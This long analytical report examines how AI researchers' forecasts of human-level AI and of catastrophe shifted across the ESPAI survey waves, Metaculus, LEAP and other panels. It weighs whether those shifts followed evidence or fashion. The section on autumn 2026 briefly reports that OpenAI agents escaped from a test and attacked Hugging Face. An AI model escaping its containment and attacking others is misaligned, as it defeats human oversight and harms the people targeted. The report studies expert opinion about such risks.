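Respondents also seem to have had a low opinion of the public discussion. When the 2023 survey asked how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research, 44% said "to a large extent" and 11% said "almost entirely". Only 16% chose one of the two lowest answers. Respondents who attributed the concerns largely to misunderstanding are unlikely to have taken their view of the danger from the newspapers, but they could still have been influenced by coverage of how capable the new systems were.

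The median risk hadn't changed at the height of the first alarm, but it rose from 5% to 10% in the fourth wave, in December 2024, after the alarm had faded. According to a Bloomberg analysis carried by the Greek news site Insider.gr in September 2026, people who predict a catastrophe had seemed to be losing the argument for most of the previous two years, while attention went to the economic effects of AI. Researchers may react late, or the lower response rate in 2024 may be involved, but their worry doesn't simply rise and fall with the headlines.

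ChatGPT's release also led to enormous growth in AI investment. In the 2023 ESPAI survey, Grace and colleagues asked how much slower AI progress would have been over the past decade with half as much of each of five inputs: researchers' effort, the fall in the cost of computing, training data, funding, and better algorithms. Respondents thought all five had contributed substantially, and the falling cost of computing most, though many answered exactly 0% or 100% and the team suspects that some misread the question. Someone who believes these inputs matter and sees spending rise has a reason to expect HLMI sooner, even if they learned nothing from the chatbot itself. This effect would also build up over time, which may partly explain why the date moved another five years between 2023 and 2024, whereas a single surprise in November 2022 would have moved it only once.

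I would give the most weight to GPT-4 and first-hand use together, and the least to the open letters. But I base that ranking on how well each explanation fits a few secondary results, and the survey was not designed to test it directly.

### A series with finer dates

Users of Metaculus, a forecasting website, can revise their forecasts at any time, so the site has a median forecast for every day, including those between survey waves. Since 2020 Metaculus has asked when the first general AI system will appear, under a definition that includes passing a two-hour conversation test and assembling a model car from instructions. The respondents are a self-selected mix of hobbyists, specialists and a few researchers, so the series can show when views changed among people who follow AI closely, but it can't replace ESPAI.

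The median for that question dropped by more than a decade in the spring of 2022, in the weeks when Google presented its language model PaLM, DeepMind its general-purpose system Gato, and OpenAI its image generator DALL-E 2. It dropped again after ChatGPT and GPT-4. A large part of the fall among these forecasters came before ChatGPT's release.

The second ESPAI wave went out just after that first drop. Its respondents could read the same papers, and many had colleagues who wrote them, yet their HLMI date was almost the same as in 2016. There are at least two possible explanations. Metaculus users may have responded to research results straight away while most researchers waited until they could use a system themselves, in which case part of the thirteen-year move in 2023 was a delayed reaction to progress from early 2022. Or the two groups may have been forecasting different things, since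 the Metaculus definition requires much less than machines that beat people at every task. In 2022, language models were getting close to meeting some parts of the Metaculus definition but to doing hardly any of the physical work that HLMI includes.

Between 2025 and 2026 the Metaculus median moved to somewhat later dates, although AI systems kept improving. In ESPAI, by contrast, every wave so far has produced an earlier HLMI date than the one before. There has been no ESPAI wave since December 2024, so it is unknown whether researchers' forecasts also moved later. Any claim that the ESPAI date kept getting earlier after its move from 2047 to 2042 is a guess.

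### Researchers who changed their minds in public

Surveys that draw a new sample each time can't track changes in individuals' views, but some well-known researchers have said publicly that they changed their minds. The clearest case is Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. He left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the New York Times that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or even longer, but no longer did.

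Geoffrey Hinton's reasons for changing his mind were mostly about how machines learn. Many copies of one model can each study different data and then pool what they have learned, which human brains can't do. He had also noticed that a large language model holds far more general knowledge than any person, in a network with far fewer connections than a brain. He concluded that the method used to train these models might be better than whatever the brain does. This was a reversal, because he had spent decades hoping to improve computer models by making them more like brains, and it came from his own research as much as from any product. He also often mentioned that PaLM, which was released seven months before ChatGPT, could explain why a joke was funny.

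Bengio also changed his view in 2023. He signed the first open letter in March, and later that year he wrote that he now expected human-level AI in 5 to 20 years, having previously expected it to take decades to a century. He said that ChatGPT and its successors had mastered language much earlier than he expected. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) cites a TED talk in which he said that people had expected to wait decades or centuries for AI, but that the wait might now be only a few years.

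These cases show that some experts with long experience changed their views in 2023, for reasons they could explain, but not how common such changes were. LeCun, the third winner of the same prize, kept his view that language models won't lead to human-level intelligence. Reporters have less reason to cover researchers whose views stay the same, so press coverage can make changes of mind look more common than they are.

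### The autumn of 2026

The warnings of late 2026 followed a run of incidents that summer, above all an attack on the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test. In September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Evan Hubinger, a head of alignment at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon's concern and put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. Several outlets used that figure in headlines, including Tom's Hardware in *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*.

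Others gave numbers in the following weeks that answered different questions, though newspapers tended to present them as comparable. Hinton said that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within ten years "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", and added that nobody knows how to estimate it. Geoffrey Irving's figure of about a half, from the Palisade Research interviews, had no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. His estimate without that condition could be much lower, depending on how likely he thinks regulation is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who has warned about AI for more than twenty years, declines to give a percentage and says that if companies build superhuman AI with present methods, everyone will die.

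Few of these statements are evidence of a change, either. Showing that Hubinger had become more worried would require an estimate from him in an earlier year. Paul Christiano's statement is an exception. He is not new to the subject, since he and Amodei were among the co-authors of an influential 2016 paper on AI safety. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Christiano said he now sees a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". The new part is the short timescale, which a survey question without a time limit might miss.

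The high numbers were not new among researchers. In December 2024, a quarter of respondents to ESPAI, an anonymous survey, gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 25% chance. Anyone in that quarter who went public in September 2026 would have seemed to be adopting a new view, though they already held it in 2024. Coxon claims that colleagues and executives are more frightened in private than they appear in the press. If he is right, public statements are a poor guide to opinion inside the companies, and a survey like ESPAI would be a better one, provided that enough of their staff were invited and answered.

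### Has anyone measured the reaction?

The only known poll of researchers since the September warnings is by Cybernews, which surveyed 103 respondents online from 1 to 9 October 2026. According to Playtech, about 55% wanted the most advanced AI development slowed (39.2%) or temporarily halted (15.7%), while 25.5% wanted to keep the present pace. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which appears to describe the same poll, concludes that unease about the pace of AI "is no longer confined to a small group of safety campaigners".

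This result is weak evidence. With about a hundred respondents, the 55% figure would have a margin of error of about ten points either way even if the sample were random, and it isn't known to be. Playtech doesn't report how Cybernews found its respondents or how many people declined. People who had written preprints, which are papers not yet peer reviewed, were eligible, so the group is broader than ESPAI's. The poll also opened nineteen days after Amodei called for slower development, when people with strong feelings about slowing AI were probably the most likely to respond.

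The word "longer" in Sandle's conclusion also needs an earlier figure for comparison, and Cybernews has none. The nearest comes from ESPAI, which asked what pace of AI progress would make respondents most optimistic. A sizeable minority chose a slower pace, 35% in 2023 and 34% in 2024. If 34% was still the true figure in October 2026, supporters of a slowdown would have had to be about 2.4 times as likely as other researchers to take part in order to produce 55%. A selection effect that strong is hard to believe in ESPAI, where the invitation doesn't mention risk, but it is quite possible in an online poll with an unknown method. The questions also differ, because ESPAI asks about AI progress worldwide and tells respondents to assume that any change in speed affects every project equally. A researcher might want the leading companies to slow down without wanting that for the whole field.

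Some other answers suggest that respondents read the terms loosely. Six said that artificial superintelligence, a system far better than the best human experts across many fields, already exists. About a quarter said that AI can already improve itself with little human help. But just over half thought general intelligence still needs a fundamental breakthrough, and 49% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. The poll is decent evidence that AI researchers in October 2026 were divided and that a substantial number wanted AI development to slow down. It can't show that any of them had changed their minds since the summer.

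The more reliable surveys all predate September 2026, so they can't show any change in expert views since then. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey cited by Portfolio, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of American adults. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study from late 2025, in which 272 experts gave 18 of 24 risks a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing much changes. These estimates are less dramatic than they sound, because the study counted a financial loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe, so a severe cyberattack could qualify without killing anyone.

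The Forecasting Research Institute opened its LEAP survey on timelines on 20 April 2026, three months before the Hugging Face incident became public. The survey asked for the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert, superforecaster and member of the public all expected it to reach between 3 and 4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR, which measures this figure, added Anthropic's Mythos model to its results. Answers from before and after that day could be compared, which the ESPAI surveys did not allow for ChatGPT's release. The comparison would show the reaction to one technical result, though, not to that summer's accidents and resignations.

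ESPAI's 2024 figures reached the press in the middle of the warnings. Portfolio used them sensibly, to argue that researchers were worried before the autumn's headlines. But a reader who skips the note on dates could easily mistake 2042 and 10% for the researchers' response to the Hugging Face incident, which happened after they answered.

The forecasts for mathematics show how quickly such answers can become outdated. In 2023, ESPAI respondents expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems that top journals would publish, and 27 to solve a long-standing open problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem. When LEAP asked experts in 2025 whether AI would solve a Millennium problem by 2040, a quarter put the chance at 81% and another quarter at only 30%, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. On 6 October 2026, while the Cybernews poll was still open,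 OpenAI published a collection of manuscripts titled "Sharing AI progress in mathematics". Mathematicians will need time to check them, and no ESPAI survey has yet covered AI researchers' views of them.

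## Do the shifts follow evidence or fashion?

The HLMI date moved by thirteen years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and changes in who answered probably explain only a few of those years. Many researchers must therefore have changed their answers. They may have learned something, or gone along with the mood of 2023, when so many people were talking about AI, or both.

A shift follows evidence if it responds to information that bears on the question and makes the forecasts more accurate, and fashion if it responds to what colleagues and the public are saying. The two overlap, because a roboticist who hears from a colleague that language models now write usable code has learned something about AI, and people who copy the prevailing view will be right whenever that view is right. Checking the forecasts' accuracy would settle the question, but nobody can do that for HLMI before the forecast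 date, so the available tests are indirect.

### Single tasks against general dates

ESPAI respondents also estimate when AI will be able to do particular tasks, such as folding laundry or producing a song that passes for a new one by Taylor Swift. Mood should affect these estimates less than those for "every task", because a researcher can compare the description with what current systems do. If excitement drove the 2023 shift, the general estimates should have moved much further than those for particular tasks.

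At first sight, the shifts followed fashion. Between the two survey waves that Grace and colleagues compared, forecasts for 32 tasks moved only one year earlier on average, while the forecast for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the forecast for FAOL moved 48 years earlier.

Comparing these shifts in years is misleading, though, because a task that is three years away can't move thirteen years closer. A fairer comparison is the percentage by which the expected wait shortened, excluding the time that passed between the survey waves. The wait for HLMI shortened by 35% (13 of the 37 years that would have remained) and the wait for FAOL by 34%.

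Accounting for elapsed time matters more for the change between 2016 and 2022. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) described the HLMI timeline as about eight years shorter than in 2016, but six of those years had passed between the surveys. The forecast date moved only about two years earlier, or about 5% of the 39 years that would have remained if it had not changed.

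Grace and colleagues give the average shift for the tasks but not the average wait, so the percentage shift can only be estimated. For the tasks to have moved by 35%, they would have had to be less than two years away on average in 2023. But proving theorems good enough for a top journal was 22 years away, and working out the physical laws of a virtual world was 12. That would leave an average of about ten months for the other thirty tasks, which is hard to believe. If the average wait in 2023 was seven years, which is a guess, the tasks moved by one year in eight, or 12.5%. On that guess, measuring the shifts as percentages reduces the difference between HLMI and the tasks from thirteenfold to about threefold.

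AI had already done some of the tasks, so their dates had no room to move. Including these tasks makes little difference. A task with no wait left adds nothing to the shift or to the remaining wait, so dropping it leaves the proportion unchanged.

How far away the forecast date was matters more. In 2016 respondents put only three tasks more than thirty years away, and the forecasts for all three have since become much earlier. The date for publishable theorems went from about 2060 in the 2016 wave to about 2045 in the 2023 wave, roughly the same shift as for HLMI, which went from 2061 to 2047. Writing a New York Times bestseller went from 2049 to around 2030. Matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, went from 2050 to 2033 or earlier. The longest 2016 forecasts came from small groups (27 people for the bestseller), so some were probably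 too long by chance. Still, these changes count against the idea that researchers revised only vague forecasts that nobody could check.

Evidence could explain the threefold difference for nearer tasks. The task questions ask when a leading laboratory could build a system to do one particular job. We can learn little about when a robot will fold shirts from a single chatbot that writes essays, code and legal summaries without separate training for each, but we can learn quite a lot about whether one kind of system could eventually do everything. However, respondents' HLMI dates differ by seventeen years depending on how the question is framed, and opinions held that loosely can change for bad reasons as easily as for good ones. Comparing task dates with general dates therefore doesn't show whether the shifts follow evidence or fashion.

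### Forecasts that have come due

AI systems have now done some of the tasks, so those forecasts can also be checked against results. The table compares the 2016 forecasts from Grace and colleagues with what AI systems have since done. The combined forecast gave each task a 50% chance of being achieved by the forecast date shown, counting from mid-2016.

| Task | 2016 forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
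| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | early 2020 | Pluribus beat professionals at six-player hold'em in July 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | early 2022 | Not achieved by then; a leading robot system of 2022 took about two minutes per garment |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time | mid-2022 | AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of players in October 2019 |
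| Write simple Python programs, such as a sorting routine, from a specification and examples | 2024 | OpenAI's Codex could do this in mid-2021 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades | early 2026 | GPT-4 could do this in March 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition | 2050 | DeepSeek reported 118 points out of 120 on the 2024 contest for its DeepSeekMath-V2 in November 2025 |

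No one officially judges when these milestones are met, and several of the dates are debatable. Pluribus never played in the World Series of Poker, and being better than 99.8% of StarCraft players is not the same as beating the best. By these dates, four of the six milestones came more than two years earlier than forecast, one came half a year early, and the laundry milestone came late.

A list like this makes experts look more pessimistic about AI progress than they are, because a task they were too optimistic about has not been done yet and so can't appear among the achievements. Laundry is there only because its forecast date has passed. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, written in early 2023, avoids the problem by counting all the tasks. By its author's judgment, the 2016 respondents had expected nine tasks to be feasible by then, and ten were. The post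 also reports a Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% earns 0.25. The respondents scored 0.21. Multiplying every predicted wait by 1.5 would have worsened the score to 0.26, and dividing every wait by 1.5 would have worsened it to 0.29.

According to one scorer, the experts of 2016 did not consistently underestimate near-term progress, at least up to early 2023. Their largest known error was a long-range one, the Putnam forecast, which was off by about 24 years. HLMI forecasts are also long-range, but one such error isn't enough to tell how the others will turn out. Mathematics may also be unusual, because a computer can check many answers automatically and so give a model a great deal of practice.

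At least one forecast from the 2023 wave can be roughly checked. Respondents gave AI an even chance of being able to download and fine-tune a language model on its own by 2028. RE-Bench compares AI systems with human experts on machine-learning problems, including fine-tuning an older model, GPT-2. A score of 1 is expert level, and the best AI score at the end of 2025 was 1.13. If RE-Bench is a fair substitute for the forecast task, AI got there two or three years early.

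### How expert panels did

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 is a cleaner test because its questions had definite answers. It brought together 169 people, including superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics. Of its 172 questions, 38 have now resolved, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. On AI, the forecasters underestimated how fast progress would be. Three questions were about scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension, and a fourth was about when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

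| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold level by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If the four results had been independent, the experts' probabilities would have implied about a 1 in 500 chance of all of them happening. But better language models were behind all four, so it is closer to the truth to say that forecasters in the 2022 tournament made one big mistake, which was to underestimate how fast language models would improve. Anyone who had made the same mistake had a good reason in 2023 to move their forecasts to earlier dates.

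The experts' smaller error on AI may partly reflect a general optimism about their own subjects. Climate specialists in the same tournament expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, but the total was 0.01 million. The superforecasters were closer on both. Specialists who expect fast progress will be more accurate when their field speeds up, so the experts' better results on AI are weak evidence that they understood it better. Across all the resolved questions, experts in their own domain and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other continuing the current trend.

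A second check comes from a survey that AI Digest, a website about AI progress, ran around the start of 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, compared the forecasts with the outcomes. Most of the 421 forecasters came through the website's newsletter and its posts on X, so they were not a sample of AI researchers. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would have extremely bad results. This makes them a useful test. If short timelines were mainly a fashion among enthusiasts, this group should have predicted faster progress than occurred.

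| Measure | At the start of the survey | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
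| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters overestimated progress on one of five benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified, which is known to be flawed. An audit that OpenAI released in February 2026 found that many of the benchmark's problems that models kept failing had tests that rejected correct solutions. The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI's o3 model had already reached 24% by the time some forecasters answered. The forecasters underestimated revenue by nearly half, even though they had shorter timelines than almost anyone else. They overestimated public concern, expecting about three times as many Americans to rank technology first as actually did.

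LEAP's experts, a more conventional group, have also underestimated the pace of AI progress so far. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that their median forecast for the longest software task AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, and that METR's measurement of Mythos in May was already 3 hours and 6 minutes. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that in 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030. In September 2026, the Chinese technology site QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the benchmark's hardest tier.

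The accuracy of later forecasts is more direct evidence in this dispute than the comparison of tasks and dates. If experts had moved to earlier dates in 2023 because of fashion, the forecasts that they and others made afterwards should have predicted faster progress than occurred. Most of those that have resolved were about right or predicted slower progress than occurred. This supports the view that the move to earlier dates was an overdue correction.

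There are two serious objections to this argument. It assumes that the conference authors who answer ESPAI had blind spots similar to those of the panel members, who are mostly different people. More importantly, being right about next year's benchmark scores may not help anyone predict when HLMI will arrive. Epoch AI found that forecasters who expected HLMI by 2030 and those who expected it later were about equally accurate on the 2025 questions. The tournament organisers found correlations close to zero between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk. A person can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still think that AI will need decades more to do every job, and Ege Erdil of the company Mechanize argues for something like this.

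The resolved forecasts therefore support the direction of the 2023 shift but don't show how large it should have been. An HLMI date of 2055 would have fitted them as well as 2047 does. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. That shortage will last for forecasts about dates decades away.

### What researchers think their colleagues think

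To follow a fashion, people need some idea of what others believe. In May and June 2022, just before the second ESPAI wave, Julian Michael, Ari Holtzman and colleagues tested how well researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text and speech, knew their colleagues' views. Their NLP Community Metasurvey, published as *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), asked people whether they agreed with a list of controversial statements and to guess how many of their colleagues would agree.

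Respondents' guesses about how many of their peers would agree were often far off. One statement was that scaled-up versions of existing techniques, given the computing power and data that might exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field. Only 17% of respondents agreed, but on average they guessed that 47% would.

Researchers already thought that nearly half their colleagues had faith in scaling, yet the HLMI date in the ESPAI wave that opened that June was almost the same as in 2016. Fashion can shift opinion if people drift towards views they believe are popular, but that had not happened by then. Something more than an impression that other researchers were optimistic probably moved the date in the following year.

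Fashion explains public statements better than survey answers. ChatGPT may have made optimism respectable, so that people who had privately been impressed felt free to say so. But ESPAI answers are confidential, and a researcher who expected HLMI by 2040 could have written that in 2022 without anyone knowing. The metasurvey is also limited evidence, because about one in twenty of the researchers it was aimed at took part, and their beliefs about scaling in language research don't show when they expected machines to do everything.

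In 2023, ESPAI asked 671 respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. 44% answered "not much", 46% "a moderate amount" and 10% "a lot". Although the forecasts are widely spread, the 44% figure alone doesn't show false consensus. In any spread of opinions, the middle half are fairly close to the median, so the 44% could be right about themselves. AI Impacts also has each person's own forecast, and comparing the two would show whether the people who claim to agree really are near the middle. The other 56% believe their view differs at least moderately from the typical one, which one would not expect in a field where people are mainly trying to conform.

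The case that experts borrowed their opinions is stronger for catastrophe. Respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median for extinction or disempowerment as the whole group. As AI Impacts argues, this shows that committed worriers don't produce the headline figure. But respondents who have hardly thought about the subject may be applying ordinary caution to a powerful new technology, or repeating a figure they have heard. Repetition is less likely, because the median for the whole group didn't rise in 2023, when people were talking about the risk most.

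The frontier-company researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues took explosive growth more seriously than the academics did. Peer influence could explain this difference, but so could access to information. Company researchers see unreleased systems, and one of the concerns interviewees raised most often was that progress would speed up out of public view. LEAP, with a larger sample, found only small and rarely significant differences between computer scientists, economists, people in industry and people in policy. About half of all the variation in its forecasts was between individual experts. If professional circles set their members' opinions, we would expect more disagreement between the circles and less within them.

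The best data on influence come from people who answered the same question twice. In summer 2025 and spring 2026, LEAP asked its panel to place AI's impact by 2040 on the forecaster Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale. Level 7 on the scale is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average rose only from 7.18 to 7.25.

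The public read the same news, so a general mood should have moved them too. Superforecasters moved most, and they have a record of changing their forecasts for good reasons, which favours evidence over fashion. But they began well below the experts, and the gap fell from 0.36 to 0.17 between rounds. The institute had published the first round's results in the meantime, so some superforecasters may have moved because they saw what the experts had said. That can be sensible for a non-specialist, but it looks the same as following one's peers. Individual changes also went both ways. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% rose by more than that and 11% fell by more.

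*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* finds that surveys, prediction markets and models based on trends in computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. The review treats their agreement as a reason to take the signal more seriously, but warns that all the methods share limitations. The agreement would be stronger evidence if the methods were independent, but people who trade on prediction markets read the surveys, and people who build models choose assumptions knowing what others have concluded. Still, the models rest partly on measurements rather than opinion, such as the price of chips and how much companies spend on them.

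### Changes of mind that people can see coming

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, suggested a different kind of test in *Predictable Updating About AI Risk* (2023). He argued that many people can predict they will worry more about AI once they are talking to systems plainly cleverer than they are instead of just reading about them, and that if they expect to worry more later, they should worry more now. Carlsmith himself had put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5% in a 2021 report, and he later raised it to more than 10%.

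The argument relies on the rule that a person's probability estimate today should equal the average of the estimates she might hold later, each weighted by how likely she thinks it is. Suppose she now gives catastrophe a 5% chance but thinks it 70% likely that AI will do most office work better than people within ten years. She knows she will raise her estimate to 20% if that happens and lower it to 2% if it doesn't. The weighted average is 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 2%, or 14.6%, so her 5% is inconsistent with her own expectations. She should either raise it to about 15% today or decide that 20% would be an overreaction and plan not to go that high. By the same rule, someone at 5% can consistently give at most a 25% chance to ever reaching 20% or higher, because 0.25 × 20% is already 5%.

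Carlsmith's argument allows for people learning from what they see and being surprised by it. It rules out only changes of opinion that a person expects on balance, so expecting evidence that might go either way is also fine. But becoming more worried may be less predictable than he supposes. Years of using chatbots that cause no disaster could make people relax, as they have about many new technologies. Someone who thinks they are as likely to relax as to become more worried has nothing to adjust.

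An expert who expects her estimate to change has good reason to change it now if she will be better informed later, but not if she will only be more excited. If she expects to panic because everybody around her is panicking, the change would be fashion, and making it early would only spread the error. In both cases, a change that people can predict but don't make points to a mistake, either in today's estimate or in the later one.

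The test is inconclusive for the HLMI date. All three changes between waves were towards earlier dates, but the first was only a year, and if each direction were equally likely, three in a row would happen one time in eight. Forecasts that respond to evidence shouldn't drift smoothly either. Each year without HLMI is slight evidence that it is further off, so the date should slip a little when not much happens and jump when something does. If a forecaster's curve has a shape of 1, the expected wait never gets shorter, so a forecast of 45 years in 2016 would still be 45 years in 2022, which gives 2067. With a shape of 2, the date would slip by only about a year, to 2062. The combined 2016 forecast lay between these, and the 2022 respondents said 2060. Their forecast had therefore moved earlier by somewhat more than the single year suggests, and the small change between the two surveys may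 hide a modest response to GPT-3 and the other advances of those years.

The risk answers are a sharper test of Carlsmith's prediction, because AI became far more vivid in 2023 than in any other year on record. The median estimate for extinction or disempowerment didn't move that year, so the simple version of his prediction failed, at least among researchers, many of whom had known for years what such systems could do. Then in 2024, by Portfolio's figures, the median doubled from 5% to 10%. Most of the progress in those fourteen months can't have surprised the group, since the 2023 respondents had expected nearly all of the 39 tasks to become feasible within ten years. If they became more worried only because what they expected had started to happen, then by their own standards either 5% was too low in 2023 or 10% was too high in 2024. They would have had a good reason if progress was faster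 than they expected, or if experiments had shown that AI systems were harder to control than they thought. The survey had no question about their reasons. However, the mean rose much less than the median, so there may be little change to explain.

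## What does this mean for forecasts of future expert opinion?

The respondents who gave 2042 as the year by which they expect HLMI answered in December 2024. Anyone who quotes that year today as the view of AI researchers is implicitly forecasting that a new survey would give roughly the same answer. That assumption is risky because the date has moved earlier in every wave since the first.

When an event is hard to score, organisers sometimes ask forecasters to predict something they can observe sooner, such as what a group of experts will say about the event in a few years. Forecasters learn by comparing their probabilities with what happened, and organisers can pay them for accuracy, but both require an outcome that somebody can look up. If humans went extinct, nobody would be left to score the forecasts, and a forecast that extinction won't happen never becomes final. HLMI is less difficult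 to score, but it may be decades away and experts may disagree about whether a given system qualifies.

Participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters put it at 1%, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, a forum post on the results. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute used its whole LEAP panel as the judge, counting AGI as having arrived once most panelists agree that it has. The median expert gave an 80% chance that they will agree before 2100 and, if they do, an even chance that it will happen by 2050. The 2050 date is easy to misquote because it assumes that the panel will agree before 2100. For someone who accepts both numbers, the outright chance reaches 50% later than 2050, when the conditional forecast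 reaches 62.5%, because 80% of 62.5% is 50%.

Governments and companies also have a reason to care what experts will say next. AI Impacts argues that policy decisions already depend on guesses about the future, so it is better to use the guesses of many fairly well-informed people than the unstated guesses of the decision-maker. If a law takes two years to pass, expert opinion may have changed by then.

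### The next ESPAI wave

Forecasting the result of the next ESPAI wave requires predicting whom AI Impacts will invite, how it will word the questions, how it will turn the answers into a date, who will reply and what the respondents will think. Most people who make such a forecast consider only what the respondents will think.

The HLMI date moved one year earlier over the first gap between waves, which was about six years, then 13 and 5 years earlier over the next two gaps, which were about fourteen months each. If AI Impacts runs the next wave in December 2026, two years after the fourth, and keeps the same method, simple rules for extending that record give quite different dates.

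| Rule | 50% year for HLMI |
|---|---|
| The expected wait stays at 18 years | 2044 |
| The date stays the same | 2042 |
| The date moves by the average change per year since 2016 (−2.2 years) | 2038 |
| The wait shrinks at the 2023–2024 pace | 2037 |
| The date moves by the average change per wave (−6.3 years) | 2036 |
| The wait shrinks at the 2022–2023 pace | 2034 |

The rules about a shrinking wait use proportional changes. If nobody had changed their view after the 2023 wave, the wait in December 2024 would have been 23 years, but it was 18, which is 22% shorter. At the same pace, the reduction over 24 months instead of 14 would be 34%. The wait in December 2026 would be 16 years if the date stayed at 2042, and a 34% reduction would make it 10.5 years. Extending the 18-year move since the summer of 2022 in a straight line would instead put the 50% year in 2027, about a year after the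 survey.

The middle of the table is about 2037, which is a reasonable central guess. Standard statistics are little help with the range, because three past changes are too few and their gaps were too different. If those changes were random draws from one bell curve, a 90% prediction interval for the next would run from 27 years earlier to 14 years later. That would put the date between 2015 and 2056, and the early end is before the first wave.

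A range from 2034 to 2044 seems fairer, with perhaps a 75% chance that the result falls inside it. The early end would require another two years like 2022–2023. The late end would require researchers to feel that little had changed since 2024. That seems unlikely for most of them, although Metaculus users did move their dates later between 2025 and 2026.

More recent polls are a weak guide to where in the range the result will fall. The median answer in the Cybernews poll that Playtech reports is that AGI is three to five years away, or roughly 2029 to 2031. That is well before 2034, but the poll's looser definition makes earlier answers likely.

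The date of the fieldwork also matters. If someone predicting the fourth wave's result in August 2026 had allowed for the attack on Hugging Face, they would have adjusted for an event that no respondent knew about when answering.

### How the date could move without anyone changing their mind

The central guess of 2037 assumes that AI Impacts uses the same method. The next table shows how that guess would change if every researcher held the views behind it but something else about the survey changed. The calculations assume that forecasts follow gamma curves with shape 1. Under this assumption, the 2023 waits of 17 and 34 years for the two framings combine to 23.6 years, fairly close to the 24 that Grace and colleagues reported.

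| Change | 50% year instead of 2037 |
|---|---|
| Company researchers with a 4-year wait make up 15% of the sample | 2035 |
| The fixed-probabilities framing gets twice the weight of the other | 2036 |
| AI Impacts counts the 5% who say HLMI already exists as certain, instead of dropping them | 2036 |
| AI Impacts corrects for low response among people with Asian degrees | 2036 |
| AI Impacts reports only the fixed-years framing | 2042 |

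A new venue list would probably matter little if it only added more conferences, because the expansion in 2023 barely changed the answers. It could matter more if AI Impacts tried to fix the gap its team sees in the sample by inviting researchers at the leading AI companies who no longer publish at conferences. If these researchers expected to wait seven years less than the other respondents, making up 15% of the sample would be enough to bring the forecast date about a year and a half closer. The sample would represent the field better, but the trend since 2016 would look steeper than it was.

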